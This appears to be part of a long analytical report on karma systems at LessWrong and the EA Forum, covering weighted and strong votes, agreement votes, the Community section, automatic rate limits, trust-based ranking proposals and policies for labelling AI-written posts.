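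The EA Forum adopted the same scale later in 2018. In its *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) listed "more 'elitist'" karma among the possible downsides. But it argued that top contributors should have a bigger say than someone who had just created an account, and that the users with the most karma held very different views. A commenter thought there was a real chance that LessWrong's karma system was subtly harming its community, in which case copying it would expose both communities to the same mistake.

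### Reasons to weight votes

The claim that established users judge better is plausible but partly circular, because they got their karma by writing things that earlier voters liked. One EA Forum user thought the people with the most karma were simply those who commented a lot in the forum's usual tone. Someone who has written twenty good technical posts can probably recognise another good one, but their vote has the same weight as that of someone who earned equal karma from a thousand agreeable comments and may not be able to.

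A better argument for weighting votes is that it limits the influence of sudden crowds. On Reddit, the top posts in a specialised community are often the ones that reached the site's main page and drew votes from people with little interest in the subject. One of LessWrong's developers thinks weighted votes prevent much of this, and that weighting was perhaps the most useful thing they had worked on there. An alignment post that spreads on social media could easily attract hundreds of new readers in a day, and without weighting their votes would swamp those of the regulars.

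Weighted voting also limits the influence of fake accounts. One banned user harassed LessWrong for years through a stream of new accounts. In 2018 the software that reversed this person's votes broke, and a moderator counted about 80 votes that got through, spread over so many comments that they did little damage. If all 80 had landed on one post, they would have moved its score by about 80 points, since new accounts have the weakest votes. Nine strong votes from users with 10,000 karma would have cancelled them, whereas equal voting would have required 80 honest voters.

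But a simple threshold could protect against fake accounts about as well as weighted voting. Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, records votes from accounts with fewer than 15 reputation points but doesn't count them. Fake accounts are therefore a good reason to treat brand-new users differently, but not to give a user with 50,000 karma a stronger vote than one with 1,000.

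One argument for weighted votes is that they push bad posts out of sight before staff have to act. A defender on the EA Forum said this helped make moderation sustainable, and that they usually agreed with the result when they saw a post voted below zero. Another user estimated that the Forum gets about 10 posts and 30 comments a day, and pointed out that volunteers moderate an Excel community on Reddit that is about three times as active. A third replied that the Forum also has to cope with crises such as the collapse of FTX, which an Excel community is unlikely to face.

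### Groupthink and hidden comments

The LessWrong post *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed") objects to what weighted voting teaches readers. Its author accepts that well-known users are usually right, and that any individual can remember that they aren't always right. But heavier votes make it look as if the community has agreed to treat these users as always right, which the author calls a catastrophe even if they almost always are. The mildest remedy the post proposes is to keep displaying weighted scores but sort posts by the unweighted ones. Another is to stop counting comment karma towards vote strength.

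A commenter on *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* replied that this wasn't enough to condemn the system. Weighting does harm if it drowns out valuable outsiders or if high-karma users have worse judgement than others, and good if their judgement is better. The post gave no evidence of either harm.

Critics on the EA Forum worry about a feedback loop in which users with popular opinions gain karma, which strengthens their votes and makes their opinions more popular. Suppose 67 users upvote only one another and 33 others do the same. The larger group's comments would at first get about twice as many points. If vote strength were proportional to karma, the ratio would grow to four to one in the next round and eight to one after that.

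The real scale is much flatter. If members of the larger group have 10,000 karma each and members of the smaller group 5,000, their strong votes are worth 9 and 8 points. When everyone strong-votes, the larger group's comments get 603 points and the smaller group's 264, a ratio of about 2.3 to one. With normal votes, worth 2 points on both sides, the ratio stays at about two to one. The loop therefore adds little to the advantage a majority has under equal voting. It matters more if dissenters are mostly new, because their strong votes may be worth 1 point, compared with 8 or 9 for established users.

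A few strong votes can also hide a comment that most voters like. In one EA Forum user's example, nine people give a comment normal upvotes worth 2 points each, and three established users strong-downvote it for 9, 8 and 7 points. The score is 18 − 24 = −6, although three-quarters of the voters approved. The nine can't easily respond, because they don't know that they are in the majority. The user suggested counting no more than a third of the votes on each side as strong when the software decides whether to hide a comment. The downvotes would then be worth 9, 2 and 2, and the score would be +5. This rule seems sensible and would keep most of the benefit of strong votes.

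### Votes that grow over the years

As members gain karma, their votes get stronger, so similar posts should score higher over time even if opinions don't change. If twenty readers with 1,000 karma each strong-upvote a post, it gets 120 points. Once they have 5,000 each, their strong upvotes would give a similar post 160. Their normal votes would give it 40 both times, because normal votes stop growing at 1,000 karma. Weighting therefore inflates scores fairly modestly among long-standing members, and faster among people still approaching 1,000.

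An EA Forum user who raised the problem of karma inflation said it was hard to measure because the number of readers had grown too. The user had written fewer than a dozen posts but already had a strong vote worth 5 points, which they thought was far too much. Whether scores rose because votes gained weight or because more people were reading, a grantmaker who compares the score of a 2019 post with that of a 2024 post is being unfair to the older one.

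One proposed remedy is to let karma decay. If a user earns 50 points a month and loses 1% of their total each month, the total levels off at 50 / 0.01 = 5,000. Vote strength would then depend more on recent contributions, and people who left years ago would return with less influence. LessWrong's developers discussed this in 2018, but neither forum appears to have tried it.

### Relying on restraint

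Users can cast strong votes as often as they like. A user with 100 karma who strong-votes on everything adds 3 points each time, while a user with 10,000 karma who votes normally adds 2. When LessWrong introduced strong votes, a user objected that the system relied on good faith but rewarded the people who showed the least of it. A developer largely agreed and leaned towards making strong votes weaker the more a person used them. The EA Forum's rules on vote strength still include no such limit.

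An EA Forum user who wanted strong votes abolished, or at least halved, thought they also favoured forceful people. She had noticed that she expressed her opinions more tentatively than many of her male friends, even when she was just as certain. She also pointed out that her co-authored post had started with 8 or 9 points, and so ranked above other new posts, because the software cast a strong upvote for each author.

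Some established users hold back from using their full voting weight. One LessWrong user with a strong vote worth 10 points rarely used it on comments because it felt too big when most comments score between 0 and 10. Another found that a large vote isn't very anonymous, since few people could have cast it, and suggested capping everyone's votes at about 5 points. This restraint makes the system fairer than the official vote strengths suggest, but it also makes weighted voting less useful, because the best judges may be the most reluctant to use their extra weight.

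### What EA Forum users said in 2025

In April 2025, an EA Forum user who thought that weighting votes by karma encouraged groupthink ran a poll on the statement "Vote power should scale with karma". More than 60 people marked their position on a slider from disagreement to agreement. Twelve of their positions are displayed beside comments. Nine of the twelve agreed and three disagreed, but four of the nine were only 56% of the way towards full agreement.

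Several supporters wanted a flatter scale. One, whose strong vote was worth 8 points, joked that the power went to their head and suggested a limit of 4 or 5. Another would have preferred vote strength to stop rising at 1,000 karma. A third proposed basing vote strength on how many different people had upvoted a user, minus how many had downvoted them, so that a small group of admirers couldn't keep adding to one person's influence.

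The firmest opponent said that after they argued against claims about race and intelligence, people went back and downvoted their older posts, which weakened their vote. On a site with equal votes, the victim of such retaliation would lose only points. The Forum's rules forbid mass downvoting, and staff can check who is responsible if they suspect it, but a few hostile votes at a time would be hard to detect.

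The same person noted that people who dislike the system have probably left, so a poll of current users will make it look more popular than it is. This is a fair objection, but the poll still suggests that the remaining users could accept a smaller gap between strong and weak voters.

### Three electorates in the 2020 Review

LessWrong's Annual Review for posts from 2020 is a better test, because the organisers counted the same ballot in several ways. The favourites were microCOVID.org, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities, and "Draft report on AI timelines", a forecast of when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world.

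| Whose votes | First place |
|---|---|
| All voters | microCOVID.org, by a very wide margin |
| Users with at least 1,000 karma | Draft report on AI timelines |
| Alignment Forum members | Draft report on AI timelines, by a wide margin |
| All voters, with 1,000+ karma users counted three times | microCOVID.org, by a wide margin |

The all-voter ranking and the ranking by established users had different winners but otherwise practically the same top ten. The only other difference was that "The ground of optimization" and "Simulacra levels and their interactions" swapped places at numbers 10 and 11. The organiser suggested extra prize money for both winners. For the previous year's Review, the organisers had found no major differences between the two groups' top ten or top 40 to 50, the range from which they chose posts for the printed book.

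Some of this agreement is automatic, because the all-voter total includes established users' votes. Even if established and newer users had unrelated tastes and contributed equally to the variation in the total, the correlation between established users' scores and the total would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. But the near-identical top ten suggests a closer match than that, so the two groups probably did like many of the same posts.

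This weakens both sides' case. If the groups mostly agree, weighting can't be protecting the top of the list from bad judgement or keeping many of the newer users' favourites off it. But the comparison covers only nominated posts and voters who cared enough to take part in a review. It doesn't measure how weighted votes affect an unknown author's post in its first few hours, when one strong vote can keep it on the frontpage for half a day longer.

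### An electorate of specialists

The Alignment Forum's separate vote count goes further than weighting by leaving out everyone who isn't a member. This helps someone looking for good alignment research, who has no use for readers' votes for a COVID-19 calculator, however deserved. In the Review, the members' ranking strongly favoured the AI report. This shows that members prefer their own subject, but not whether they are better at telling good alignment work from bad. Testing that would require comparing posts on the same subject, with later evidence about which ones held up.

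Restricting membership has its own drawbacks. In a LessWrong thread asking for feedback on the site, one user called the threshold for submitting to the Alignment Forum "way, way, way too high" and concluded that LessWrong was the real alignment forum. This seems a reasonable description of where much of the discussion happens, since anyone can reply to the LessWrong copy of a post. Another user wanted the team to split the site into one half for technical AI safety and another for rationality and philosophy.

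A small group of voters can also share a blind spot. One LessWrong user sorted alignment researchers into five rough clusters, which the user thought were about equal in size. They range from those around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think catastrophe very likely, to those closest to mainstream machine learning, who typically worry more about people misusing AI than about AI systems with the wrong goals. If existing members mostly admit people whose posts they already like, a few clusters could cast most of the specialist votes. Admitting more people would reduce this risk but make the vote less specialised, so the best threshold depends on which problem is worse. A breakdown of members' votes by outlook would help settle that, but nobody seems to have published one.

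### EigenKarma

LessWrong's developers experimented in 2017 with a version of PageRank, the method behind Google's early search results, in which a user's karma depended on upvotes from other users with high karma. A critic warned that groups could collude to raise one another's scores. *EigenKarma* (2023) describes a prototype, built by volunteers, that instead lets each reader decide whose votes count. It gives everyone a personal set of scores and has no global total.

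According to a commenter's reading of its documentation, EigenKarma splits each user's trust among other people in proportion to how often they have upvoted them. Trust then passes along the chain. Suppose there are three users:

- Ana has upvoted Ben three times and Chloe once, so 75% of the trust she passes on goes to Ben and 25% to Chloe.
- Ben has upvoted only Chloe.
- Chloe has upvoted only Ana.

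To work out Ana's scores, the software starts with all the trust at Ana. In this example, half the trust at each step goes back to her and the other half moves on according to the votes. (EigenKarma may use a different fraction.) The scores A, B and C settle where:

A = 0.5 + 0.5 × C

B = 0.5 × 0.75 × A

C = 0.5 × (0.25 × A + B)

The solution is A = 0.59, B = 0.22 and C = 0.19. Ana has upvoted Chloe a third as often as she has upvoted Ben, but Chloe's score is five-sixths of his because Ben gives all his trust to her. If the calculation starts from Chloe, Ben's score is 0.11, half what it is when the calculation starts from Ana. A thousand fake accounts that upvote one another would score zero from either starting point, unless somebody in the network upvoted one of them.

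The project's supporters hoped grantmakers would use it. A funder could start from a few interpretability researchers it already trusts and see which applicants score highly. Supporters also thought it would be suspicious if someone had worked for two years and no trusted person had found the work useful. That test would be harsh for researchers without connections, who already find it hard to get references, and for anyone whose work doesn't appear on the forums.

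Commenters raised other problems:

- People upvote good writers whose taste in other people's posts they don't share, and many good voters never write anything.
- Prolific authors gain too much. If Ana upvotes 20 of one author's 200 posts and all 5 of another's, the first gets four times as much trust, although she liked only a tenth of their work. Capping how many upvotes to one person count would help.
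- A system that shows people more of what they already like could create filter bubbles, and readers would no longer know what the community as a whole was paying attention to.
- Anyone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusts. A member of the project conceded this.

In early 2023 the volunteers were testing EigenKarma with Apart Research, Superlinear Prizes and a few other communities, and the lead developer wanted $75,000 to work on it for a year. A commenter opened a prediction market on whether LessWrong or the EA Forum would adopt it by 2025. Neither appears to have done so, and there seems to be no later news of the project. Advogato, an earlier website with a trust-based ranking, had also failed, though the commenter who mentioned it didn't know why.

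Some LessWrong users have suggested nearly the opposite, which is to give more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. X does this with Community Notes, the corrections that its users write on one another's posts. Its software predicts each rating as:

rating = general mood + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's polarity × note's polarity)

Polarity is a rater's or note's position on whatever divide best explains the ratings, often roughly left against right. If only one side likes a note, polarity accounts for its high ratings and its helpfulness stays low. X displays a Community Note when its helpfulness reaches 0.4. On a forum, the divide might separate Yudkowsky's admirers from mainstream machine-learning researchers, and a post that impressed both would rise. The method needs enough ratings from each side, so a technical post with forty readers might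 never get a reliable score. LessWrong's team would also have to run it or help, because only the site's administrators can see how everyone voted.

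## What else have forums changed, and did it help?

LessWrong and the EA Forum have kept weighted votes, and most of their other reforms deal with different weaknesses of karma. They have added a second vote for agreement, moved the posts with the broadest appeal off the main list, restricted users whose comments score badly, and begun labelling AI-written text. Neither site seems to have published a randomised comparison for any of these changes, so the evidence is mostly before-and-after figures, small surveys, and the opinions of staff and users.

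### Agreement votes

With only one kind of vote, a reader who thinks a comment is wrong but well argued can't upvote it without seeming to endorse it, or downvote it without making a useful argument harder to find.

LessWrong first tried to fix this with a much more complicated ballot, which it tested on a single discussion thread, *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022). Besides the usual vote, readers could rate a comment on four scales: true or false, clear or muddled, on the mark or missing the point, and seeking truth or seeking conflict. They could also add emoji for scepticism, enthusiasm, surprise and empathy. Only the usual vote changed the author's karma. The designer hoped the ballot would teach readers, even those who rarely voted, what makes a good comment.

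Several users found the voting scales overwhelming, and some complained that they overlapped, since a "true" comment usually also "seeks truth" and "hits the mark". One thought the scales would mainly help newcomers, because most comments get few votes and no reply, and a "muddled" vote at least gives the writer something to work on. Users also disagreed about the first scale, "true" or "false". One preferred "agree" to "true", because a vote depends on the reader as well as the comment. Another wanted to keep the original labels because they thought agreement had nothing to do with quality.

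LessWrong settled on separate votes for karma and agreement. After trying them on more than 15 threads, the team turned them on for all new comment threads on 24 June 2022. Agreement votes can be strong or normal, like karma votes, but they don't affect the order of comments. The next day Reinstein (2022), in *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?*, suggested that the EA Forum do the same. The EA Forum did so about two months later, ending its own trial early because too few authors had opted in.

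One LessWrong user had wanted a vote on truth and feared the agreement score would measure only how much a commenter resembled everyone else. They had a comment at +8 karma and −9 agreement, couldn't tell what the combination meant, and found it more discouraging than ordinary downvotes. Another user thought people who would otherwise have explained their objection in a reply would settle for clicking "disagree". Lauren Maria, in *lauren maria s shortform*, made the same complaint about the EA Forum.

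A third critic wanted approval and agreement to stay combined in one vote, because they would rather recommend comments they thought were right. A member of the LessWrong team replied that this makes sense when a thread exists to answer a question, but that a discussion can become an echo chamber if readers vote up whatever matches their main beliefs. The team member wanted karma to reward contributions that help people find the truth, including thoughtful arguments for unpopular positions.

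If readers used the two votes independently, the scores should often differ. Within months of the EA Forum's launch, a user plotted karma against agreement for its comments and found a strong relationship, though the user gave no correlation figure. Other users suggested three explanations:

- Readers may overrate comments they agree with, which is the bias the second vote was supposed to remove.
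- People may tend to agree with true comments, and true comments may also tend to be more useful.
- Comments that more people read collect more votes of both kinds.

The third explanation could produce a strong correlation by itself. Suppose each comment's two scores are its number of readers multiplied by two unrelated rates, one for approval and one for agreement. If both rates vary equally and all the scores are positive, the correlation between the logarithms of the scores is:

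r = V(readers) / (V(readers) + V(rate))

V is the variance of the logarithm of each quantity. If the number of readers varies twice as much as the rates on this measure, r is 2/3 even if approving of a comment has nothing to do with agreeing with it. Comparing only comments with the same number of readers would remove this effect, but nobody appears to have done that. The plot therefore doesn't show that the reform failed, though several users have admitted that they still let agreement affect their karma votes.

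Another user noticed that the EA Forum comments with the most agreement all defended the movement's leaders or their decisions against criticism. Those votes may reflect solidarity more than a judgement of the arguments. Strong votes also made agreement scores hard to interpret. One LessWrong commenter saw a comment at −10 after a single vote and thought this was absurd.

The biggest limitation for researchers is that agreement votes apply only to comments. An alignment post still gets one kind of vote, so a reader who admires an experiment but rejects its conclusion has the same two poor options as before. EA Forum users have asked for agreement votes on posts, and the team said it had started with comments because that was technically easier. But a post can make many claims, and an overall agreement score wouldn't show which ones readers doubted.

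### Reactions and hidden scores

LessWrong tried emoji-style reactions again in an open thread in May 2023. The EA Forum later added a small set of reactions to comments and combined them with the agreement vote. It also removed strong agreement votes, so one person could no longer move the agreement score by ten points. Karma and agreement votes stayed anonymous, but the other reactions showed the reader's name. The team wanted to make positive feedback easier to give, which could matter to an author who would otherwise get none. It doesn't seem to have published figures on whether reactions kept people writing.

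Reactions can also influence later readers. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* complains that icons beside a line of text distract people before they have formed an opinion, and that readers see the author's name, karma and agreement score before the comment itself. Its author proposed moving some of this information below the text and hiding scores for the first hour after a comment appears. The author expected hiding scores to help most, because a lucky strong upvote would be less likely to prompt others, though this change would not alter the visibility effect.

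A member of the LessWrong team replied that choosing what to read is the main thing people do on the site. The team member reads perhaps a tenth of what they scroll past, and whether a comment has 2 points or 35 strongly affects that choice. They also often upvoted posts that seemed to have lost points by accident, which they couldn't do if scores were invisible. Such upvotes matter because, by default, a post at −5 disappears even from the list of all posts. The author suggested collapsing a comment only after at least two people had downvoted it, which would protect it from a single annoyed reader without hiding any scores.

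LessWrong lets users hide each author's name until they hover over it, and its newer feed shortens comments and puts the scores underneath. The EA Forum lets readers hide karma on comments, but its team has found that very few people use such settings. Hiding scores may help a careful reader judge a post independently, but it can do little to make the totals more reliable while nearly everyone else sees them.

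### The EA Forum's Community section

The EA Forum's analysis of its top posts led to a more direct reform. On 10 February 2023, Lizka, Phadke and Clifford (2023) announced in *"Community" posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more* a month-long test that moved Community posts into a separate section further down the home page. The section showed three posts at a time. Comments on Community posts disappeared from the list of recent discussion, and readers could reverse both changes in their settings. Only moderators and other Forum staff could apply the Community label, because the team worried that authors would avoid it to keep their posts on the main list.

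In the same update, the team ended an earlier experiment with subforums, which were meant to help specialised posts. Since October 2022 it had opened subforums for effective giving, bioethics, software development, and forecasting. People hardly used them, and authors also posted most of the same material to the frontpage. The team estimated that the whole Forum had slightly under 10,000 monthly users, of whom 1,000 to 3,000 posted or commented. Splitting them up left each group with very few people to talk to. The Community section instead kept everyone in one place and moved the posts that attracted the largest crowds.

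Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues (2023), in *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)*, reported that total engagement was 7% lower than in the previous month, and engagement with Community posts 8% lower. If Community posts had previously taken up 30 of every 100 hours people spent on the Forum, they would then have taken up 27.6 of 93, still about 30%. Time spent on other posts would have fallen by 6.6%, from 70 hours to 65.4. By these figures, the section hardly changed how people divided their time, and specialised posts gained no readers overall.

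This could be good or bad news. The team's main fear was that the change would hide conversations the movement needed to have, so it was pleased that Community posts were still among the most viewed, including a difficult discussion with 159 comments. But a commenter on the report noted that users apparently liked the section because it kept them out of arguments they didn't want to spend time on, yet the time they spent there had barely fallen relative to everything else. They may have been choosing these discussions more deliberately, but we can't tell from the totals.

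Most users who answered a survey said they liked the change. Of the 45 who rated it from 1 to 7, 33 chose 5 or higher.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 10 |

The average rating was 5.3. The team also conducted at least 20 interviews, and later heard from people who said they visited more often because they could find useful posts. These results are encouraging, but people who had stopped visiting were probably less likely to answer. Lizka and colleagues wished they had written down predictions beforehand. Without predictions or a comparison group, the team could easily count a small change as a success.

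A commenter suggested an A/B test, which would show the new page to a random subset of users, because before-and-after totals can't identify a cause. A developer agreed that the Forum underused A/B tests but said that maintaining both designs at once would have taken a lot of work. That objection applies mainly to the redesign of the whole site, which the team released at the same time as these results. Testing the position of one section should have been easier.

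Lizka and colleagues called the section a "bandaid" on broader problems, including low-quality discussion and readers not finding what would be most useful to them. A later comparison by a team member supports that modest assessment. Among posts of roughly similar quality that the team member had picked for the Forum's email digest, Community posts still averaged about 100 karma and the others about 80. The team member was the only judge of quality and described the comparison as bad and subjective evidence.

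The new section's longer-term effects are even harder to judge. According to *what are we doing about the ea forum jan 2025* (2025), use of the Forum had fallen steadily since early 2023, when the section appeared. The section may have had little to do with the decline, because the FTX collapse and a bestselling book had brought unusual numbers of visitors in 2022. The team recognised that the section might have discouraged some people who write popular Community posts, but nobody seems to have measured this. *moving on from the ea forum* reports that the decline stopped in 2025, even as the site's staff fell from about five full-time positions to about two.

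After the test, the team collapsed the section's list by default in March 2023 and, according to a note in *Forum update* (2023), later lengthened it from three posts to five. Deciding what belongs there remains difficult. In 2023 a user objected that criticism of the movement would automatically get second-class status. The team had considered moving organisations' updates back to the main list, but decided this would favour organisations over their critics, whose posts would stay in the section. In August 2025, *The 'community' tag is problematic* revived the complaint. Lizka, who had left the team by then, agreed that the boundary had always been fuzzy and said they still often saw posts on the wrong side of it.

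### Giving specialised posts more time

Moving Community posts off the main list frees space there, but new posts can still push a specialised one down. One EA Forum author complained that a piece that took five months had spent less than a day on the frontpage, while a link that took five minutes to post could get more engagement.

The Forum has tried several remedies. In 2022 it began returning selected posts to the top of the page, with a star beside the title. One staff member made the final choice, and could pick a post because it was important or because a boring title or unlucky timing had kept readers from seeing it. This could directly correct some accidents of early voting, provided the staff member came across the post.

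In 2023 the team also began testing a "slower" frontpage on a third of users. For people who visited rarely, it gave more weight to karma and less to age, similar to lowering the gravity constant in the ranking formula. Good posts would stay visible until occasional visitors returned, but posts that got early upvotes by luck would presumably stay visible longer too. The team doesn't seem to have published the result of this experiment. It also tried recommending older posts beside the one a person was reading, after finding that few readers reached the recommendations at the bottom.

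### Automatic rate limits

In 2023 LessWrong began automatically limiting how often poorly rated users could post. Moderators were reviewing about 20 posts and comments from newer users every day and found the work tiring, particularly deciding when to intervene. Public interest in AI had also brought a surge of new users that April.

The system uses a person's total karma and the net karma of their last 20 posts and comments, leaving out their votes for themselves. It also counts how many different people have downvoted that recent work, to stop one angry voter or a small group from silencing someone. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* lists the thresholds as of 25 January 2025. These are the main ones:

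| Total karma | Karma on last 20 items | Different downvoters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Any | Any | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| −1 or less | Any | Any | 1 comment a day, 1 post per 2 weeks |
| Below 2,000 | 1 or less | Any | 3 comments a day |
| Any | −1 or less | 3 | 1 comment an hour |
| Any | −5 or less | 4 | 1 comment a day |
| 500 or less | −15 or less | 4 | 1 comment per 3 days |
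| −1 or less | −30 or less, from the past month | 5 | 1 comment a week |
| −1 or less | −60 or less | 5 | 1 post per 4 weeks |

The weekly comment limit originally applied regardless of total karma. The team narrowed the harshest limits after deciding that it had no measure of downvotes good enough to avoid punishing the wrong people. It now uses them for users the site as a whole seems to consider a net loss, who can try again after about a month.

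Counting different downvoters protects people less than it appears to. Suppose someone with 300 karma has written 20 recent comments. Fourteen have one upvote each, and three have two upvotes and one downvote, each downvote from a different person. Each of these votes is worth 1 point, so the 17 comments total +17. The last three comments are replies in an argument with a user who has 10,000 karma and strong-downvotes all three, which subtracts 27 points and brings the total to −10. That user is also the fourth different downvoter, so the commenter is now limited to one comment a day, although 20 of the 26 votes were upvotes.

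The system's designer has admitted this flaw. People who comment a lot collect a few downvoters even if most readers like their work, so a single strong downvote can trigger the limits. The designer suggested asking downvoters whether they also wanted the person to comment less in general, and counting only those who said yes. A user who had run into the limits doubted that people would answer objectively or read enough of someone's history to judge.

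The same user sarcastically advised other commenters never to reply to a bad comment on their own post, but to strong-downvote it and move on. Anyone who hit a limit, the user added, should write comments too dull to attract votes until the unpopular ones dropped out of their last 20. This is Goodhart's law applied to moderation, because someone who wants to speak freely again gains more by writing bland comments than by making a good argument that might divide readers. The designer had noticed this incentive but planned to deal with it only if people began exploiting it.

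The designer also answered the charge that the limits punish disagreement. The designer said that high-quality criticism of LessWrong's usual opinions often does very well there, and that people who complain about downvotes have mostly written something unclear or repeated an old argument without answering the standard replies. But the designer thought that poor posts usually gain points if they agree with the consensus and lose them if they oppose it. If so, the limits restrict careless critics but not careless supporters. New researchers with unusual ideas about alignment may be especially likely to be limited, because they have little karma and the team holds newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard.

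The team believes the limits affect very few people, and it added a public record of them to its moderation page. But one user became more reluctant to strong-downvote anything except spam and obvious nonsense, because the vote could now lead to restrictions on the author. If many people feel the same, the limits could make downvotes rarer on a site where people already hesitate to use them.

The EA Forum later replaced its own automatic limits with LessWrong's, partly because more new users were posting weak AI-generated material. A commenter proposed restricting people only if their karma was low and about two-thirds of the votes on their work were negative. In the example above, only 23% of the votes were negative, so the limit wouldn't apply. The commenter also wanted a quick appeal to a human moderator, and manual review before any limit on established users. The team said it would consider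 these ideas once it had more data, but it doesn't seem to have published any.

### Machine-written text

AI models let people write clear, confident prose with little effort, which weakens one of the reasons karma has worked at all. Explaining an idea clearly used to take effort and some understanding, so readers could treat clarity as a rough sign of thought. Suppose a forum gets 100 careful posts and 100 careless ones, and 80 of the careful posts but only 30 of the careless ones are easy to read. An easy-to-read post then has a 73% chance of being careful. If AI makes 95 posts in each group easy to read, the chance falls to 50%. If careless authors also publish twice as many posts because each takes less time, it falls to 33%.

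Readers who know a subject can still spot an empty post, but only by reading it closely, and many voters don't know the subject. Explaining its policy, the EA Forum's team described posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, surrounded by padding. A LessWrong moderator reported seeing posts that were clearly low-grade AI output reach about 20 karma. One user offered an AI-written comment as a decent example, then changed their mind after others pointed out how little it meant. If busy readers upvote such posts before anyone looks closely, the ranking can keep the posts visible for hours.

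AI could also help good research find readers. A careful scientist who writes badly, or whose first language isn't English, might get a fairer hearing with its help. The forums have to work out how to allow this without letting fluent writing hide a lack of thought.

LessWrong's earlier rules told authors to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. Moderators enforced this fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. In 2026 the site adopted a stricter and more uniform rule that AI output must go in a separate block that names the model. Light editing and direct translation of the author's own writing don't count as AI output, but text that borrows an AI's wording does, even if a person assembled the post. Software now screens posts by established users as well as newcomers, and automatically rejects those that look too machine-written outside the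 marked blocks.

The team's main argument is that a post should be its author's testimony. When someone writes that a result surprised them, readers take this as a fact about the author. If a model added the phrase, or strengthened a claim while polishing it, readers get a false impression of what the author believes. An author who can't explain a confident sentence because they never held that opinion has misled readers, even if the sentence is true.

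Several established authors objected. Neel Nanda often dictates a draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He thought the rule would force him to put a label on several popular posts that readers would take as a sign to ignore them. He said he would have broken the policy or published elsewhere. A moderator replied that cleaning up dictation was a different matter, and that none of his examples would have triggered the detector. Nanda then offered to vouch for every claim as if he had written it himself, but the moderator didn't trust authors in general to judge this correctly.

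Another author's experience supports the moderator. Two-thirds of the way through a long series written by dictation and AI clean-up, this author reported that the result was no worse than their usual writing. They later said that the drafts were basically useless and that they were replacing almost every sentence. The text had seemed clear to them because they already understood the ideas, but it didn't explain those ideas to anyone else. The author mostly blamed their own dictation. Still, the case shows how easily a writer can mistake smooth prose for a finished explanation.

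Others objected to the details. One user asked whether adopting a single phrase from a conversation with an AI would count as borrowing its language. Many couldn't tell the marked blocks from the rest of the post, because only the font was different. One moderator thought that more than three-quarters of LessWrong's users would be making a mistake if they relied heavily on AI for writing, and wanted the blocks to look like quotations.

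For AI-written posts, the EA Forum chose what its team called a "liberal" option. At first, authors who had used AI to write a substantial part of a post had to say so at the top. Moderators could move poor AI-written posts off the frontpage, and would ban people who tried to build their reputation by mass-producing thoughtful-looking replies with AI. The team rejected a ban on AI writing because some authors find AI helpful and some readers don't mind it. It also decided against relying on votes alone, since readers would waste too much time finding out which posts were empty.

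Self-disclosure of AI use worked badly. Some authors added needless warnings after using AI only for research or feedback, while others published low-effort generated posts and stated that they had substantially edited and endorsed the text. On 3 July 2026 the Forum therefore stopped asking authors and began labelling posts automatically with Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. A post either gets no label or is labelled partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can check the result before publishing and ask moderators to correct it afterwards. The team set the thresholds to let some posts with a little AI text go unlabelled, which reduces the risk of wrongly labelling human work.

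Moderators found Pangram "remarkably accurate" when they used it to settle disputed cases, though they gave no error rates. Automatic labels remove the advantage that dishonest authors had over honest ones. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether labelled posts get less karma, which would show whether readers use the labels when they vote.

A detector can recognise only how a text is written. An author who accepts a false result from an AI and rewrites it in their own words gets no label, while an author who checks every claim but lets a model write the final draft gets one. One EA Forum user objected to the policy for this reason. Another replied that readers deserve to know whose words they are reading, and that karma would separate good research from bad. That puts a lot of trust in karma, especially for technical work that few voters can check.
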